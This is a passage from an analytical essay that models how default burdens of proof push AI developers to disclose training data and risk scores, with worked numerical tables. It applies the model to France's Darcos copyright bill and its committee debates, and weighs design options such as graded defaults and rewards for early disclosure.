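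Suppose V is 80 and D is 100. A developer that doesn't know its score and can't find out has nothing to disclose, so it faces the default burden of 100 and leaves. But its expected risk is only 50, and if the regulator had set the burden at 50, the developer would have stayed and kept 30.

If the developer could investigate, and disclosure were free, it would have an 80% chance of finding a score below 80 and would then earn 40 on average, so investigating would be worth 32 to it. Raising D to 200 wouldn't increase that value, because the developer can lose at most 80, by being driven out. Once D passes V, a higher default puts no more pressure on this developer.

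The default still puts pressure on richer developers. Suppose 100 large developers earn 200 each and 100 small ones earn 80 each. In each group, 20 developers can't learn their scores. The other 80 have evenly spread scores and pay 10 for proof.

| Default | Large developers that disclose | Small developers that disclose | Small developers that leave |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 60 | 40 | 40 | 0 |
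| 80 | 56 | 56 | 0 |
| 100 | 72 | 56 | 44 |
| 110 | 80 | 56 | 44 |

Raising the default from 80 to 100 brings disclosures from 16 more large developers and drives out 44 small ones. About 20 of those departures are no loss, because those developers have true scores above 80 and would have left even if the regulator had known every score. The other 24 would have stayed. Eight leave because of the cost of proof, and 16 because they can't prove anything.

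Small firms are vulnerable because an audit costs them nearly as much as it costs a large firm. The trade association CCIA Europe made a similar objection to the European Parliament's copyright proposals. According to Brussels Signal's *Tech industry sounds alarm over EP’s report on AI and copyright*, it called the proposals a "compliance tax" and argued that broad licensing duties would hurt start-ups that can't afford long negotiations.

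Open-weight developers, which let anyone download their models, may earn almost nothing from users in a particular country, so even a mild default could exceed V. They can't recall copies already downloaded, but they can exclude a country from the next licence. Meta did this in 2024, when its licence for the Llama 3.2 models that process images withheld rights from companies and individuals based in the EU.

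Companies that build on other developers' models face a different problem because they may never have seen the original training data. A committee of France's National Assembly discussed whether to cover such companies when it examined the Darcos bill on protected works. Éric Bothorel, a deputy, proposed an amendment from the French telecoms federation that would have limited the bill to model providers and excluded providers of AI systems. The committee's rapporteur, Maurel (2026), in *Rapport fait au nom de la commission des affaires culturelles*, opposed this because such firms adapt models, sell them and profit from the content used. Maurel added that mere users, such as the armed forces ministry, would have no trouble clearing themselves, but this does not cover a start-up that adapts and sells a model, since it is a provider.

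### The warnings from French industry

Ten days before the bill was due in the Assembly in November 2026, French digital industry groups warned that some AI models might become unavailable in France. Boero (2026) pointed out in *Les Français privés de certaines IA ?* that the groups gave no example.

Mistral, the best-known French AI developer, also opposed the bill. Le Fil IA's *IA et droit d'auteur* (2026), a news summary written by AI agents, reports that Mistral's chief executive, Arthur Mensch, cited technological sovereignty, competitiveness and defence, and preferred a tax. AFNUM, which represents the digital industry, wanted the two sides to negotiate instead of going to court.

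A warning that names no company is hard to judge. A developer has the same reason to threaten to leave before a vote whether or not it is bluffing. It could make the threat more believable by publishing what it earns in France.

In May, 81 cultural organisations answered that sacrificing intellectual property was not an act of sovereignty, according to Le Fil IA. In Maurel's report, the deputy Jean Bodart recalled that rights holders at a round table that month said their main targets were the American and Chinese giants, not Mistral. That is only partly reassuring, because the bill would apply to Mistral too. Another deputy noted that the publisher Nouveau Monde Éditions already accuses Mistral of exploiting more than 200 of its books.

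Maurel answered the threat of withdrawal by citing the EU debate over making streaming platforms invest in European works. Opponents predicted that Netflix, Amazon and Disney would leave Europe, but they stayed. Béatrice Piron, another deputy, made the same argument about the EU's data protection law, saying that global companies adapted to it because the European market was worth it.

These cases suggest that large companies rarely abandon a valuable market over a predictable cost, but copyright damages are less predictable. Bodart cited the Anthropic settlement, which came to about $3,000 a book. At that rate, a developer that earned $30 million in France would owe all of it for 10,000 books if a French court found the use unlawful. The streaming precedent, though good evidence about Google, is therefore weak evidence about a small developer. Leaving the market also wouldn't cancel claims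 over what a developer had already done.

Developers seem more likely to settle than to withdraw. The bill's sponsors hope it will lead both sides to negotiate and sign agreements, according to the Sénat. Deputies told the committee that some digital companies had already begun signing contracts to avoid lawsuits. But a developer can pay an author for a licence without revealing how it trained its model.

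Suppose the presumption would cost a developer 100, disclosing its records would cost 60, and an author would settle for 40. The developer would settle for up to 60, but would produce the records if the author asked for more. A harsher default may therefore get authors better terms without the public learning anything.

### Would the regulator hold to the default?

A default influences developers before they decide whether to disclose. If they stay silent anyway, the regulator may no longer want to apply it.

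In the earlier case, D is 100, disclosure costs 10 and the silent developers average 95. A regulator that wants burdens to match risks would now rather impose 95 than 100. If developers foresee this, fewer disclose, the silent group becomes safer on average, and the regulator wants to lower the burden again.

| Burden that developers expect for silence | Who discloses | Average score of silent developers |
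| --- | --- | --- |
| 100 | Scores up to 90 | 95 |
| 95 | Scores up to 85 | 92.5 |
| 92.5 | Scores up to 82.5 | 91.25 |
| 90 | Scores up to 80 | 90 |

The process ends at 90, the same burden a sceptical regulator would have imposed with no default, so a default that nobody expects the regulator to apply has no effect.

A government is more tempted to back down when many developers stay silent together, because applying the worst case to all the leading companies might take products away from millions of people. The French government already seems reluctant. Le Fil IA describes it as torn between supporting its AI champions and protecting creators, and reports that it prefers negotiation to litigation. One amendment, published by the Assemblée nationale, would let a judge pause cases for up to 12 months during collective negotiations, so a developer could delay a case by opening talks.

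Committing in advance doesn't always help, though. In *Evidence Games*, Hart, Kremer and Perry (2017) compared a decision-maker that fixes its responses beforehand with one that decides after seeing the evidence, and found conditions under which the two do equally well. Ali and colleagues place this result among studies of when the receiver of evidence gains nothing from commitment.

In the running example, there are four main conditions. Every developer wants a lower burden, whatever its score. Evidence is free to show and impossible to fake. The regulator only wants each burden to fit the true risk. Finally, a developer tells the whole truth if it would do equally well by hiding part of it, which Hart, Kremer and Perry call "truth-leaning".

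The earlier case, in which a quarter of developers don't know their scores, fits these conditions. A sceptical regulator in that case assumes that silent developers score 66.7. Now suppose the regulator can commit to any default, and that we measure its mistakes by the squared gap between burden and true score, so that large errors count for much more than small ones.

| Default the regulator commits to | Average squared error |
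| --- | --- |
| 50 | 521 |
| 66.7 | 370 |
| 80 | 453 |
| 100 | 833 |

The best default is 66.7, which the regulator would have chosen anyway. A higher default leads more of the informed developers to disclose, but the regulator then overestimates the uninformed ones by so much that its total error rises.

Commitment becomes useful when disclosure is costly. If proof costs 10 and every developer knows its score, keeping the default at 100 instead of lowering it to 90 halves the average squared error, from 6.7 to 3.3. Commitment can also help if the regulator wants developers to investigate or keep records, because they have to pay for that work before they know how the regulator will treat them. And it can help if people other than the regulator need the information, such as authors whose books a developer may have used. All three conditions apply to AI, so a regulator would probably gain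 from committing to its default.

Legislators could write the default into a statute or let private parties enforce it, as California does with chemical warnings. But officials then couldn't easily spare an honest developer whose situation the drafters didn't foresee.

### When the regulator can use what it learns

Developers may also fear that a regulator will use whatever they disclose to justify stricter rules. The running example does not account for this fear, because its regulator always sets the burden equal to the score. A regulator with more discretion could base its demands on how much a developer can bear.

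Suppose a regulator can demand any amount of safety spending, and a developer that refuses has to leave the market. The regulator wants as much spending as it can get, but knows only that developers' earnings, V, are spread evenly between 0 and 100. As with the shop that set a price for a buyer, its best demand without more information is 50, which drives out half the developers. If a developer proves its exact earnings, the regulator will demand all of it, and the developer keeps nothing.

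Developers and the regulator can both do better if developers disclose a range for their earnings. For example, a developer that earns 80 proves only that it earns between 50 and 100, and one that earns 40 proves only that it earns between 25 and 50. The regulator then does best to demand the bottom of each range, because a higher demand would drive too many developers away.

| What developers disclose | Who stays | Average safety spending | Average amount developers keep |
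| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Nothing | Half | 25 | 12.5 |
| A range | Nearly everyone | 33.3 | 16.7 |
| Exact earnings | Everyone | 50 | 0 |

*Voluntary disclosure in bilateral transactions* (Glode, Opp and Zhang, 2018) studies this kind of bargain between a buyer who knows what a product is worth to them and a seller who sets the price. The buyer discloses just enough to make the trade happen and never discloses everything, because private information is the buyer's only source of profit. Ali and colleagues found a wider range of stable outcomes, mainly because Glode and colleagues rule out some of the beliefs that the buyer and seller might hold about unexpected statements. When Ali and colleagues assume that people are truth-leaning, the only outcomes left in their pricing example are also those in which no worthwhile trade is lost.

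Unraveling still occurs if, in any group of silent developers, those with the best news gain by disclosing it. For them to gain, the regulator must follow a known schedule in which a lower score always means a lower burden. Unraveling can fail when the regulator is free to take away whatever a developer would have gained by disclosing.

A default can outweigh some of this fear. If a developer expects the regulator to add x to its burden because of what it discloses, it discloses when

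r + c + x ≤ D.

If D is 100 and c is 10, a developer with a score of 30 will tolerate an x of up to 60, but one with a score of 80 will tolerate only up to 10. The more dangerous developers are therefore the first to stop disclosing when developers fear stricter regulation.

A regulator that wants disclosure has to promise to treat silence harshly and to limit how it uses what developers disclose. American law offers an example of such a limit. In 2008, as Ali and colleagues recount, Congress barred health insurers from basing their contracts on genetic test results. An AI law could likewise let officials use training records to interpret safety tests but not to impose new duties. Officials might then discover a serious hazard in those records and be unable to act on it. An exception for emergencies would fix that, but the broader the exception, the less developers would trust the promise.

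If a default accepts ranges as answers, developers will probably give ranges. Glode and colleagues point to a similar pattern in finance, where rating agencies publish a few broad grades when the borrower pays but provide continuous scores when investors pay. They conclude that in a setting like theirs, regulators need only punish false statements and can let the parties choose what to disclose. But their model includes only a buyer and a seller, and leaves out anyone else who needs the exact fact, such as an author or a researcher.

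### Design choices and their costs

A drafter can keep small developers in the market with a **graded default**, which is lower for firms that earn less. In the example with 200 developers, a default of 70 for the small ones would keep all 44 that a default of 100 drives out. But only 48 small developers would disclose, instead of 56, and one with a score of 95 could stay in business under a burden of 70. Large companies might also move their riskiest models into small subsidiaries.

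The EU already asks smaller firms for less detail in their training summaries. As Maurel explains, under its template, most developers list the top 10% of the web domains they collected data from, while smaller firms list only the top 5% or 1,000 domains, whichever is fewer. This makes compliance cheaper for small firms, but an author whose work appeared on a minor website learns even less from their summaries.

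**Time to comply** helps developers that can find the answer but don't have it ready. Another amendment published by the Assemblée nationale would let an author ask how a developer had used their works in training, and would presume use if the developer refused or didn't answer within 60 days. This would add a true worst-case default to the French bill, because silence alone would trigger the presumption. But the wait can also delay disclosure by 60 days, which is a third of a model's commercial life if the developer replaces its main model every six months. Prisca Thevenot, a deputy, also proposed waiting six months before the law took effect, but Maurel opposed this as too slow for creators who were already losing income.

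An **exemption for justified ignorance** would spare developers that kept proper records and still couldn't find the answer. If they were assigned their expected risk of 50 instead of the default, all 20 of the ignorant small developers in the example would stay. Piron told the committee that keeping a register of training data, which he called ordinary management, would be enough to rebut the French presumption. But the bill doesn't include that rule, and officials would have to judge each register under an exemption. The exemption would also let some dangerous models through, since about four of those 20 developers have true scores above 80.

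If confidential channels cut the cost of disclosure from 10 to 5, four more large developers and four more small ones would disclose under a default of 100. But the public would learn less, and false or incomplete answers would be harder to catch. Bodart warned that a developer that alone controls its data could give a judge a partial or cleaned-up version, and the judge would have no way to tell. A rival or an author might notice what was missing, but neither would see a confidential disclosure.

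**Rewards for early disclosure** can work better than a harsher penalty. Suppose the regulator keeps the default at 100 and takes 10 points off the burden of any developer that discloses, which cancels the cost of proof. All 80 informed large developers then disclose, as they would under a default of 110. So do 64 small ones, compared with 56 under a default of 110, because the reward also helps those that a default of 100 already drives out. But unless the regulator pays the reward in money, it audits dangerous models less strictly than their scores warrant.

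Any reward for disclosure also has to depend on disclosing the right information. One amendment, published by the Assemblée nationale but rejected in committee, would have lifted the French presumption for any provider that met the EU's transparency duties. A developer could then have trained on a novel from a website outside the top 10% it had to list, published the required summary, and escaped the presumption without revealing anything about the novel.
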